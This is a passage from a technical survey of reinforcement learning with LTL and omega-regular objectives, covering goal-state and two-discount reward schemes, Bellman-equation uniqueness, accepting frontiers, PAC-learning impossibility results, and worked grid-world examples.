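All four follow from a thought experiment in which a run continues in the original product and we toss a biased coin at each accepting transition. The coin lands on "goal" with probability 1 − ζ, and the run reaches the goal state if it ever does. A run with *K* accepting transitions therefore misses the goal state with probability $\zeta^K$. For an accepting run, *K* is infinite, so the run reaches the goal state with probability 1. If a run is rejected, *K* is finite, but the run still reaches the goal state with probability $1 - \zeta^K$, which is the only reason $P_{\text{goal}}$ can differ from $P_{\text{acc}}$. Since $\zeta^K$ is positive when *K* is finite, a policy with $P_{\text{goal}} = 1$ must produce accepting runs with probability 1.

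The difference is small if ζ is close to 1. For any finite *K*,

$$1 - \zeta^K = (1-\zeta)(1 + \zeta + \dots + \zeta^{K-1}) \le (1-\zeta)\,K.$$

A rejected run takes all its accepting transitions before it settles in a rejecting component. Let *f* be the expected number of accepting transitions that a run takes before it settles in any component. In a finite product this number is finite. Averaging the inequality over all rejected runs gives

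$$P_{\text{acc}} \;\le\; P_{\text{goal}} \;\le\; P_{\text{acc}} + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

### How close to 1

There are only finitely many memoryless policies, and at least one of them is optimal. Let δ be the difference in $P_{\text{acc}}$ between the best policies and the best of the others, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest *f* of any policy. Suppose ζ is so close to 1 that $(1-\zeta) f_{\max} < \delta$. Then for any policy that is not optimal,

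$$P_{\text{goal}} \le P_{\text{acc}} + (1-\zeta) f_{\max} < P_{\text{acc}} + \delta \le P_{\text{acc}}^{\text{best}} \le P_{\text{goal}}^{\text{best}}.$$

A policy that does not maximise the probability of acceptance reaches the goal state with a lower probability than the best policy does. Every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal state therefore also maximises the probability of acceptance. If the automaton is good for MDPs, such a policy also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. When $f_{\max}$ is above δ, the threshold is $1 - \delta / f_{\max}$.

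In the second grid with *p* = 0.9, the agent now prefers the safe policy because it reaches the goal state with probability 1. The risky policy reaches it with probability 0.9, because a run produces accepting transitions forever if it gets to cell 2 but none if it gets to cell 1.

For these two policies alone, δ is 0.1. The risky policy takes an average of 0.9 accepting transitions before it settles (the move into cell 2), so the inequality requires ζ above about 0.89. But any ζ ranks the two policies correctly. The fourth statement implies this for every task that some policy satisfies with probability 1, because a policy with a lower probability of success always has a lower probability of reaching the goal state.

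The threshold matters when no policy is certain to succeed. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to a dock and can choose between two routes. One is a one-way corridor that passes ten docks and ends in a pit. The other leads, with probability 1/2, to a room with a dock that the robot can visit forever, and otherwise to an empty room that it cannot leave. The corridor never satisfies the formula, but it reaches the goal state with probability $1 - \zeta^{10}$:

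| ζ | Corridor | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

With ζ = 0.9, the agent would choose the corridor and fail every time. The theorem's threshold is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95, slightly higher than necessary, since the agent's choice changes at about 0.933. A learning agent cannot compute either figure in advance, because both δ and $f_{\max}$ depend on the unknown probabilities.

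### A goal state beside a trap state

The goal state and the trap state are both absorbing, and a program can end the episode in either. The labels of a run determine whether the automaton enters the trap, but no label leads to the goal state, which exists only in the learning problem. After training, the program removes the goal state, and the agent must keep satisfying the formula for as long as it runs.

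The trap needs no penalty here. It gives a reward of 0, as does everything else except the goal state, so no policy can do worse than 0. In the flag task and the first grid, the trap was attractive because entering it ended the penalties, but here there are none to escape. Pits and other dead ends get the correct value in the same way, although the program cannot detect them.

A reward of zero for each step has the same drawback as the equation for *V* in the flag task. Once the robot is in a room with a dock, stepping towards the dock and stepping away from it both have the value 1, because the robot can still come back. If the agent always breaks ties between the highest-valued actions in the same way, it may walk into a corner and stay there, never reaching the goal state. The theorem does not cover this agent, since its policy doesn't maximise the probability of reaching the goal state.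 The researchers let their agent choose uniformly at random among the actions with the highest value. Some of these actions make progress, so the agent keeps producing accepting transitions.

### Experiments on 24 models

The researchers built the method into a program called Mungojerrie and tested it with Q-learning on 24 models. Mungojerrie also contains a model checker, which knows the true probabilities and can compute how often a learned policy satisfies its formula. The default settings were ζ = 0.99 and 20,000 episodes. Each result is an average of three trials. A selection:

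| Model | Product states | Satisfaction probability of the learned policy | Agent's own estimate | Learning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Second grid | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 5 × 5 grid from Sadigh and colleagues | 75 | 1 | 1 | 10.82 |
| Traffic lights from Sadigh and colleagues | 462 | 1 | 1 | 2.89 |
| Small frozen lake | 48 | 0.823 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Three-way duel | 13 | 0.397 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
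| Two agents on a 12 × 12 grid | 62,207 | 1 | 1 | 717.6 |
| Mutual exclusion protocol | 780,504 | 1 | 1 | 3.61 |

The learned policy was optimal in every model but one, where it fell short by 0.01 because many policies had almost the same value. The reward is 1 and there is no discounting, so the agent's value for the starting state is also its estimate of the satisfaction probability. These estimates were never off by more than 0.03.

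The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The protocol with 780,504 product states took under four seconds because almost any behaviour satisfies its formula, while the two agents on a grid needed twelve minutes. The tests also provide little evidence of how the method would perform without tuning, because the researchers changed the default settings for most of the models. They did not compare their reward with any other.

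In one of the models, used to measure the effect of ζ, the agent makes a single choice between two chains of 20 states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a rejecting component. The second has none until it reaches an accepting component at the end. Only the second satisfies the formula, and because it does so with probability 1, the theory allows any ζ. With small ζ, however, the first chain reaches the goal state almost as reliably as the second. If there are 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.75, the probabilities of reaching it are 0.997 and 1. The program treats values within 0.01 of each other as equal by default, so the agent would choose between the chains at random and satisfy the formula half the time. In the experiment, the satisfaction probability was 0.5 for low values of ζ and then jumped to 1. As ζ increased further, the agent's estimate for the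 first chain kept falling towards its true value of 0, which it reached at ζ = 0.9999.

### Rare rewards

A value of ζ close to 1 makes undeserved rewards less likely, but it also delays deserved ones. The agent needs an average of 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions to get a reward, which is 100 for ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 for ζ = 0.9999. In the second grid, where the safe policy produces an accepting transition every second step, the agent would wait about 200 and 20,000 steps for these two values. Two of the larger grids in the experiments used ζ = 0.9999. In both, the robot had to collect three types of coupon while incurring at most one of two types of penalty. For the larger grid, the researchers raised the limit on episode length from the default of 30 to 14,000.

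Short episodes can bring back the fault that the goal state was meant to remove. Suppose a program stops every run in the second grid after 30 steps and counts it as worth nothing if the agent has not reached the goal state by then. With ζ = 0.99, the safe policy has made 15 accepting transitions by that point and has reached the goal state with probability 0.14. The risky policy has made 30 if it survived, so its probability of having reached the goal state is 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.23. The agent again prefers the policy that accepts more often. To avoid this, the program must either allow episodes much longer than the expected wait for the goal state or update the last entry as if the run had continued.

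A reward can thus be correct in theory and still be hard to learn from. Hahn, Perez and colleagues distinguish faithful rewards from effective ones in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*. A reward is faithful if its optimal policies also maximise the satisfaction probability, and effective if it also lets an ordinary algorithm find those policies. One way to make rewards more frequent is to give a small reward at every accepting transition and choose the discounting so that the total still approximates the satisfaction probability.

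## Two discount factors and the value of a trap state

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach. Their method uses the product with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, as the goal-state method does, but it has no goal state. The reward $R$ and the discount factor $\Gamma$ both depend on whether the current product state is accepting:

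$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \Gamma(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting} \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Both factors are below 1, and γ is the larger. The return of a run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ is $R(s_0) + \Gamma(s_0)R(s_1) + \Gamma(s_0)\Gamma(s_1)R(s_2) + \dots$

If γ were exactly 1, steps outside accepting states would cost nothing, and a run with *K* visits to accepting states would have the return

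$$(1-\gamma_B)(1 + \gamma_B + \dots + \gamma_B^{K-1}) = 1 - \gamma_B^K.$$

This is also the probability that the run would reach the goal state if ζ = γ_B. The expected return is the same, but with γ_B = 0.99 the agent receives 0.01 at every accepting state instead of waiting about a hundred accepting transitions for a reward of 1.

### Why one factor is not enough

If γ_B equals γ, the new reward is the old reward for every accepting step, multiplied by 1 − γ. It then has the fault that the second four-cell grid exposed. There, the safe policy visits a *g* cell on every second step for ever, and the risky policy stays in a *g* cell for ever with probability 0.9 and otherwise enters the trap state. With γ_B = 0.99, the values from the start are:

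| γ | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

As γ rises, the values approach the satisfaction probabilities, 1 and 0.9. To see how fast γ has to rise, suppose a run passes through *n* other states between visits to an accepting state. The value *v* of the accepting state satisfies $v = 1 - \gamma_B + \gamma_B \gamma^n v$, so

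$$v = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n\,\dfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}.$$

If both factors approach 1 at the same rate, *v* approaches 1/(*n* + 1), which is the frequency of the visits. For *v* to approach 1 whatever *n* is, γ has to approach 1 faster than γ_B does:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} = 0.$$

One way to achieve this is to set $1 - \gamma_B = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which pairs γ_B = 0.99 with γ = 0.9999. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that under this condition, the value of every state under every memoryless policy approaches the probability of satisfying the Büchi condition from that state.

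The proof separates runs by where they settle. A run that settles in an accepting component keeps returning to some accepting state, whose value approaches 1 by the calculation above. If the run takes *m* steps on average to reach that state, discounting multiplies its return by at least $\gamma^m$, which also approaches 1. A run that settles in a rejecting component can collect rewards only before it settles. If settling takes *m'* steps on average, the expected return is at most $1 - \gamma_B^{m'}$, which approaches 0. A run that goes straight into the trap state gets exactly 0 for any choice of factors, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty.

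### A gamble on the shorter route

The theorem describes a limit, and a program has to use a particular γ. Suppose a robot can take a safe route, which reaches an accepting loop after 100 steps, or a risky one, which reaches it after 5 steps with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a trap state. The robot accepts at every step of the loop, so the loop has value 1. The safe route is then worth $\gamma^{100}$ and the risky one $0.5\,\gamma^5$:

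| γ | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent takes the risky route and fails half the time at a task it could have completed every time. The trap state has the correct value in every row. The error is in the value of the safe route, which discounting reduces by almost two thirds. The agent switches to the safe route when γ rises above about 0.9927.

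As with ζ, γ always has a threshold above which the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues show that γ is high enough once each policy's value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half the smallest difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities. In the example that difference is 0.5, so $\gamma^{100}$ must exceed 0.75, which requires γ above 0.9971. A learning agent is given neither the difference nor the length of the route.

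The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the return by a tenth of a percent. In one task, a robot on a grid of 20 cells had to settle in a cell labelled *a* or *b* without ever entering *c*, and it slipped sideways in a fifth of its moves. From one corner, the shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering *c*. After 100,000 episodes the agent had learned a detour that avoided *c* with probability 1. Its value estimates were less accurate in two cells next to *c*, where a single slip determines whether a run is worth 1 or 0.

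These episodes lasted only 100 steps, so even a robot that accepts at every step collects only 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The cut-off does no harm here, because the update adds the estimated value of the next state even on the last step. In the other task, a robot had to travel forever between its charger and a baby's bed, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult whenever it woke the baby. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940, and the agent again learned a suitable policy.

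### A value that equals itself

Since the trouble comes from γ being too low, it is tempting to set it to exactly 1, and several later papers allowed this. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show what can go wrong. Q-learning and similar methods look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of its successors. For a fixed policy π and the two-discount reward, it is

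$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma_B + \gamma_B \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,V(s') & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting} \\ \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The value $V$ of a trap state that leads only to itself satisfies $V = \gamma V$. If γ is below 1, the only solution is 0. If γ is 1, the equation becomes $V = V$, so every number is a solution.

In their example, one action leads from the start to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state, and the robot stays forever in whichever state it reaches. The equation sets the accepting state's value to 1 but does not restrict the rejecting state's value. If a program initializes that value to 2, no update will change it, and the agent will choose the action that always fails. Larger rejecting components have the same problem. For example, if a robot moves back and forth between two rejecting cells, the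 equations require only that the cells have equal values.

Xuan and colleagues prove that with γ = 1 the correct values are the only solution if every state in every rejecting component has the value 0. A program can give trap states this value because it can find them in the automaton. Finding unmarked pits would require the world's transitions, and finding rejecting components that depend on the policy would require both the transitions and the policy.

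A γ slightly below 1 makes the solution unique again, but wrong values can be extremely slow to correct. Each Q-learning update in a one-action trap state multiplies a wrong value by 1 − α(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99999 and α = 0.1, halving the value takes about 690,000 updates. A program can avoid this by setting the value of trap states to 0, but it can't do so for dead ends it hasn't identified.

### Starting from zero

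The obvious precaution is to start with 0 everywhere. The values inside rejecting components are then correct from the outset, and for a fixed policy they stay correct, because nothing leads out of such a component to a state with a positive value. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that the remaining values converge too, when a program knows the transition probabilities and updates all states together. A single update may not reduce the largest error at all, because only accepting states discount anything. But every other state outside the rejecting components has some chance of leading to an accepting state or out of this group of states, so the error shrinks over several updates. After *k* updates it is at most

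$$\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma_B)\,\varepsilon^{n'}\bigr)^{\lfloor k/(n'+1) \rfloor}$$

times the error at the start, where ε is the smallest positive transition probability and *n'* is the number of non-accepting states outside rejecting components. In their three-state test case, with γ_B = 0.99, the bound promises a reduction of 1% every three updates. The error did take three updates to fall by the first 1%, and then fell by 1% every two.

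The bound is much weaker in a noisy world. With *n'* = 10 and ε = 0.1, it guarantees a halved error only after about eight trillion updates. This is the worst case, and actual convergence may be far quicker.

Xuan and Wang leave open what happens when the policy changes during learning, because a new policy can create new rejecting components out of states that already have positive values. When the transition probabilities are known, value iteration that starts from zero gives the right values. After *k* rounds, each value is the best return possible in *k* steps, and since no reward is negative, the values rise towards the true optimum. But with γ = 1 the agent may still choose badly between states of equal value, as the robot does when it wanders in a room with a dock. Setting γ below 1 makes the cell nearer the dock worth slightly more.

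Q-learning has a further problem because it learns from individual random outcomes. Suppose a robot can step back and forth between two cells. From one of them it can also jump across a gap, which leads to an accepting loop half the time and to a trap state otherwise. Both cells have a value of 0.5. If the early jumps go well, the estimate for jumping may climb to 0.7, and with γ = 1 the estimates for stepping between the cells will follow it. Later failures bring the estimate for jumping back to about 0.5, but the estimates for stepping stay at 0.7 because each is updated from the other. The agent then prefers pacing to jumping and never succeeds, even though its estimates started at zero. The goal-state method can fail in the same way, since it also has no discounting, and Bozkurt and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping γ below 1.

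The average-reward method of Kazemi and colleagues (2026) avoids discounting, but it does not cover "never enter *b*" or any other rule whose violation leads to a trap state.

### Several accepting sets

Translation tools often produce automata with several sets of accepting states. Such an automaton accepts a run if the run visits each set infinitely often. For G F *a* ∧ G F *b*, which means "keep visiting *a* and keep visiting *b*", the automaton has one set for *a* and one for *b*. If every visit to either set earned a reward, the agent could stay at *a* for ever and keep earning rewards without satisfying the formula.

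*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) prevents this with an "accepting frontier", a list of the sets the agent still has to visit. The agent earns a reward for reaching a set on the list, and the program then crosses that set off. When the agent reaches the last remaining set, the program puts all the others back. With two sets, the first visit to either earns a reward, and after that the agent has to alternate between them to earn more, so staying at *a* earns one reward in total.

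They suggest discounting by a constant η below 1 where the agent receives a reward and by 1 everywhere else, so the criticism by Xuan and colleagues applies. Their proof that the policy with the highest expected return maximises the satisfaction probability also treats that return as proportional to the probability of reaching an accepting component, which overlooks rewards collected on the way to a rejecting one. In the corridor with ten docks and a pit at the end, η = 0.9 would give the robot that ends in the pit 65% of the full return, as ζ = 0.9 did.

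Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, found a different problem. Their robot starts in one of eight rooms around a corridor. It must keep entering rooms *a* and *b* from the corridor and never enter any of four forbidden rooms. The automaton has one trap state for runs that have entered a forbidden room and one state for all other runs. The product is therefore in the same state whenever the robot is in the corridor and has not entered a forbidden room. Under a memoryless policy, the robot chooses the same room every time, so it never visits both *a* and *b*.

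The frontier records which room comes next, but the agent doesn't see it. As in the key-and-door problem, the reward depends on history that the state leaves out. In this example, the same automaton state occurs with different frontiers, contrary to Hasanbeig and colleagues' argument that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state.

Oura and colleagues solve the problem by adding one bit per accepting set to the automaton state. A bit changes to 1 when the agent visits its set, and all bits return to 0 when the agent has visited every set. This expands their two-state automaton to four states. In 100 training sessions, the agent learned to alternate between the rooms. It learned faster than with a standard conversion to a single accepting set, which fixes the order of the visits and rewards the agent less often. The bits can multiply the number of automaton states by up to $2^f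 - 1$ for $f$ sets. Their theorem guarantees only a positive probability of satisfying the formula, and they left maximising that probability to future work.

### Smaller rewards at first

A route that passes several accepting states and then fails can seem valuable early in training. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) therefore adds a counter to the product, which records how many accepting states the run has visited, up to a maximum *K*. The reward at an accepting state is $R_n$, which depends on the count *n*, and the discount factor is $1 - R_n$ there and γ elsewhere. A run that accepts at every step still has a return of 1, because $R_n + (1 - R_n) \times 1 = 1$ for any $R_n$. With a constant reward *U*, this is the 2019 scheme with γ_B = 1 − *U*.

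In one test world, a row of nine accepting cells ends in a non-accepting cell that the robot can't leave. The correct route passes through a random gate, which lets the robot through with probability 0.8, and reaches an accepting cell ten moves from the start, where the robot can stay. With γ = 0.99, the correct route is worth about 0.72. A constant reward of 0.1 makes the row worth about 0.61. If the reward rises with the count from 0 to 0.1, the row is worth only about 0.3, so the agent can distinguish the two routes much sooner.

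They also propose a way to choose the parameters. Let $C_\varnothing$ be the expected number of accepting states before a run settles in a rejecting component, $C_F$ the expected number of other states before it settles in an accepting one, and $N$ the expected number of steps between accepting states after that. They recommend

$$U = \frac{1}{C_\varnothing}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{C_\varnothing N + C_F},$$

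and say that this generally suffices if the best policy's satisfaction probability is about 0.5 above the next best. It does not suffice for the safe and risky routes above, where the difference is exactly 0.5. There $C_F$ is 100 and $N$ is 1. The risky route passes no accepting states before the trap, but even with $C_\varnothing$ rounded up to 1 the formula gives γ ≈ 0.9901, and the agent still gambles. The formula is better used as a first guess.

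### Measuring what the agent has learned

At γ = 0.99, a graph of the agent's return would show the gamble as an improvement over the safe route. Test runs are more direct, but they can miss rare failures. If a patrolling robot has a one-in-a-million chance per lap of entering a trap state, it will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 laps. But over an infinite run it enters the trap with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

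Shao and Kwiatkowska therefore used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability that a policy satisfies the formula. Every 10,000 training steps, their program combined the world and the current policy into a model for PRISM to check. The earlier Mungojerrie experiments had also used a model checker on learned policies. Checking repeatedly during training shows how quickly each method reaches a good policy and how good its final policy is.

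They compared their method with three earlier ones, repeating every experiment 100 times. They also tested a technique from reward machines that uses each move in the environment to make extra updates for every automaton state.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Random gate | The counter with extra updates learned fastest; the 2019 two-discount and goal-state methods were slower, and a frontier method failed to converge |
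| Frozen lake, 8 × 8, where two moves in three go sideways | The counter with extra updates was optimal after about 150,000 steps; the earlier methods were barely starting to converge at 1.2 million |
| Office with icy patches | The counter with extra updates took 27.5 seconds to find the optimal policy, the extra updates alone 70.2, and the counter alone 96.8 |

On the lake, where the robot could choose either of two camps to keep visiting, the extra updates alone did almost as well as the combination, so much of the advantage there came from reusing experience, which would also work with the older rewards. The comparison ran the two-discount method with γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 instead of the original 0.99 and 0.99999, so it does not show how the method would have performed with its original settings. On the gate task, raising *U* to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 made the new method miss the optimal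 policy, while γ = 0.995 or *U* = 0.01 did no harm.

PRISM needs the true transition probabilities, which the researchers knew because they had built the test worlds. Hasanbeig and colleagues tried instead to estimate the probabilities from the agent's experience and compute a satisfaction probability during learning. Their calculation starts at 0 in the automaton's trap states and at 1 everywhere else, then repeatedly replaces each value with the average over the next states for the best action. Without discounting, a value that starts too high can again stay too high forever. A robot in an unmarked pit keeps the value 1, and so does a robot that can wait safely at the start, even if every route to its goal leads through fire. The calculation therefore gives the highest probability of staying out of trap states, which can be far above the probability of completing the task.

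## What finite experience cannot establish

A model checker needs the true transition probabilities, but a learning agent has only the transitions it has observed. Yang and colleagues proved that, for most formulas, no fixed number of observed transitions is enough to guarantee a near-optimal policy in every environment.

### The guarantee

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee uses two small numbers, ε and δ, chosen by the user. A policy is ε-optimal if its probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the highest possible. A learning algorithm is PAC for a formula if, in every finite MDP, it observes some number *N* of transitions and then returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each training run must have at least a 95% chance of producing a policy within 0.1 of the best.

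*N* may grow at most polynomially with the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. It may also depend on the formula, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if there is a fixed number *H* such that the first *H* labels of a run always determine whether the formula holds. These formulas, which they call finitary, are the ones that are both safety and co-safe, such as *a* ∧ X *a*. "Eventually reach the dock" is not finitary, because a successful run can take arbitrarily many steps to reach the dock. The corridor task, the flag task, G ¬fire and G F dock are not finitary either.

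### Two worlds that look the same

The proof uses two versions of the three-state world from the background section, in which the agent has to get from *g* to *h* and avoid the dead end *q*. In the first version, action 1 leads to *h* and action 2 to *q*, each with probability *p* per attempt. The second version swaps the two actions.

In each version, always taking the right action succeeds with probability 1 and always taking the wrong one succeeds with probability 0. Any departure from *g* that leads to *h* in one version leads to *q* in the other, so any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two versions add up to 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both.

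Until the agent leaves *g* for the first time, its observations are equally likely in both versions. The probability that it sees no departure in *N* attempts is $(1-p)^N$. For *p* = 0.0001 and *N* = 1,000,

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

In about 90% of training runs, then, the agent has no evidence about which action is better. Whatever policy it returns is wrong in one of the versions. In at least one of them, it therefore returns a good policy in at most 1 − 0.905/2, or about 55%, of training runs. In general, the PAC guarantee requires

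$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With δ = 0.1, this is about 16,100 transitions for *p* = 0.0001 and 1.6 million for *p* = 0.000001. Any *N* chosen in advance is insufficient if *p* is small enough.

A finitary formula avoids the problem because a transition too rare to observe has little effect on the probability of satisfying the formula within *H* steps. If the task is to reach *h* within 100 steps and *p* is 0.0001, the right action succeeds with probability about 0.01 and the wrong one with probability 0, so both are ε-optimal for ε = 0.05. Without a time limit, the same rare transition changes the satisfaction probability from 0 to 1.

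To cover all other formulas, Yang and colleagues relabel the states. For any formula that is not finitary, they find a stretch of behaviour that determines whether the formula holds if it repeats forever, but a different continuation can reverse the result after any finite number of repetitions. For G F dock, the robot is at the dock on every step so far but could still leave permanently. Giving *g* and *h* the label {dock} and *q* the empty label turns the two worlds into a counterexample for this formula, with the same lower bound on *N*.

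The bound applies even to an algorithm that can try any action in any state on demand, so resetting the agent to the start after each mistake doesn't remove the bound.

### Measuring the dependence on rare transitions

Yang and colleagues also tested existing methods on two tasks, combining each of five reward functions, including the goal-state and two-discount rewards, with each of three learning algorithms. The first task was F *h* in the world above, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 transitions. For each setting, they repeated the training many times and recorded how often the policy was within 0.1 of the best.

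With the two-discount reward and Q-learning, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of transitions grew, but it rose later for smaller *p*. The other combinations behaved similarly. Yang and colleagues say the number of transitions needed for a 90% success rate grows exponentially. But they reduced *p* by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth proportional to 1/*p*, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential across their settings.

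The second task was F *goal* on a grid with two kinds of cell. In white cells, the agent failed to move with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and in red cells it got stuck forever. Again, the number of transitions needed depended on the probabilities. The theorem is needed to show that a better algorithm is impossible, but experiments like these show that the dependence appears well before the probabilities become extreme.

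### A parallel result for safety

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety formulas. In their example, a robot can stay in one safe room or move permanently to another. In one version of the world, the first room has a tiny probability of becoming unsafe at each step, and in the other version, the second room does. Staying in the room that cannot become unsafe satisfies the formula with probability 1, and staying in the other satisfies it with probability 0. They showed that some safety formula has no PAC algorithm, whereas Yang and colleagues give a counterexample for every formula that is not finitary.

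Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if a small change in the transition probabilities does not make a good policy bad. Discounted reward has this property. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.01 for each safe step and γ is 0.99. The sound room then has a value of 1, and a room that fails once in a million steps has a value of 0.9999, even though the probability of staying safe forever is 1 in the sound room and 0 in the other.

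They also prove that no discounted reward on the original world, even one that uses the entire history, can replace the goal "eventually reach *b*" in every world. For any rewards and discount factor, one can choose probabilities so that a slow route certain to reach *b* earns less than a fast one that sometimes fails. The robot that took the shorter, riskier route at γ = 0.99 is an example, and for any higher γ a longer safe route causes the same error.

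### Traps the program knows and dead ends it does not

Neither *q* nor the red cells on the grid correspond to a trap state in the automaton. Even a thousand failed attempts to leave them do not prove that leaving is impossible.

With the formula G ¬*q*, reaching *q* sends the automaton to a trap state, so the program recognises the failure as soon as it happens. The lower bound on *N* does not change, because the agent still has to find out which action causes the failure.

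The counterexample depends on an irreversible transition in either the environment or the automaton. If the agent could return from *q* to *g*, it could satisfy F *h* with probability 1 in both versions by choosing actions at random, without learning anything. For G ¬*q*, returning to *g* would not help, because the automaton would stay in its trap state.

The theorem shows that, for a formula that is not finitary, no limit on the amount of experience needed holds in every environment. It is still possible to keep the same task by assuming some knowledge of the environment or by accepting convergence with no bound on how long it takes. Time limits, discounted operators and a ban on irreversible violations instead change the problem.

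### Supplying a recurrence time

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, obtain a PAC bound by giving the algorithm another input, the ε-recurrence time *T*. For a fixed memoryless policy, *T* is the smallest number of steps in which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of an accepting or rejecting component twice. For an MDP, *T* is the largest of these values over all memoryless policies.

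In the world with *g*, *h* and *q*, if *p* = 0.0001 and ε = 0.05, then *T* is about 30,000, because the agent needs about that many steps to leave *g* with probability 0.95. The original guarantee is impossible because it lacks the information that this new parameter contains.

Their algorithm builds a model of the product as it learns:

1. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than *k* times in a state as if it led to certain success.
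2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, which steers the agent towards actions it has not yet tried often enough.
3. It runs the policy for *T* steps from the start and updates the model.
4. It stops when it has tried every action *k* times in every state that the policy can reach within *T* steps.

With *n* product states and *m* actions, they set

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2nm/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{nT}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \right\rceil$$

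and prove that the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound is polynomial but large. In one experiment, a robot had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid that also contained a trap cell. With 12 product states, 4 actions, *T* = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for *k* requires about 71 million trials of each action in each state to guarantee a result within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every observed policy was optimal. In a second experiment, on a chain of states, far smaller values of *k* were usually enough, so the theoretical figure seems much larger than necessary.

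A user who does not know *T* can calculate an upper limit on it from the smallest positive transition probability. On the grid, where that probability is 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. Using a smaller guess saves time, but the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is below the true value.

Other methods require different knowledge. Perez and colleagues mention a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu that requires knowledge of which transitions are possible. A 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger uses the smallest transition probability. It can stop at any time and return a policy and the ε guaranteed so far. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

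### Convergence without a deadline

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, keep the original formula and allow any finite environment, but put no limit on how much experience the agent may need. They translate the task into a reward machine, and any policy that maximises the long-run average reward from this machine also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

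Their reward is for staying in an accepting loop, rather than for each accepting transition like the reward that failed in the second four-cell grid. Suppose first that the program is given the possible transitions. It finds sets of product states in which the agent can stay and keep making accepting transitions forever, and lists one action for each state in them. The agent receives 1 on every step it spends in these sets, however often the automaton accepts. If it departs from the listed actions, it gets nothing from then on. The average reward of a run is therefore 1 if the agent settles into a listed loop and 0 otherwise. In the four-cell grid, the safe policy gets an average of 1, and the risky one gets at most 0.9, its chance of success.

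If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also stores every transition the agent has seen. When a new one appears, the machine recalculates the loops and cancels the penalty for earlier departures. The number of transitions is finite, so the results eventually stop changing. However, the machine can be very large, because it may need a separate state for every set of transitions the agent could have seen so far. With 20 product states, two actions and no randomness, there are 40 transitions and up to 2⁴⁰ sets, or about a trillion.

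This translation resolves a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. They had shown that no average-reward machine can express G F *b* correctly in every world if it reads only labels. Le and colleagues' machine also reads the states and actions.

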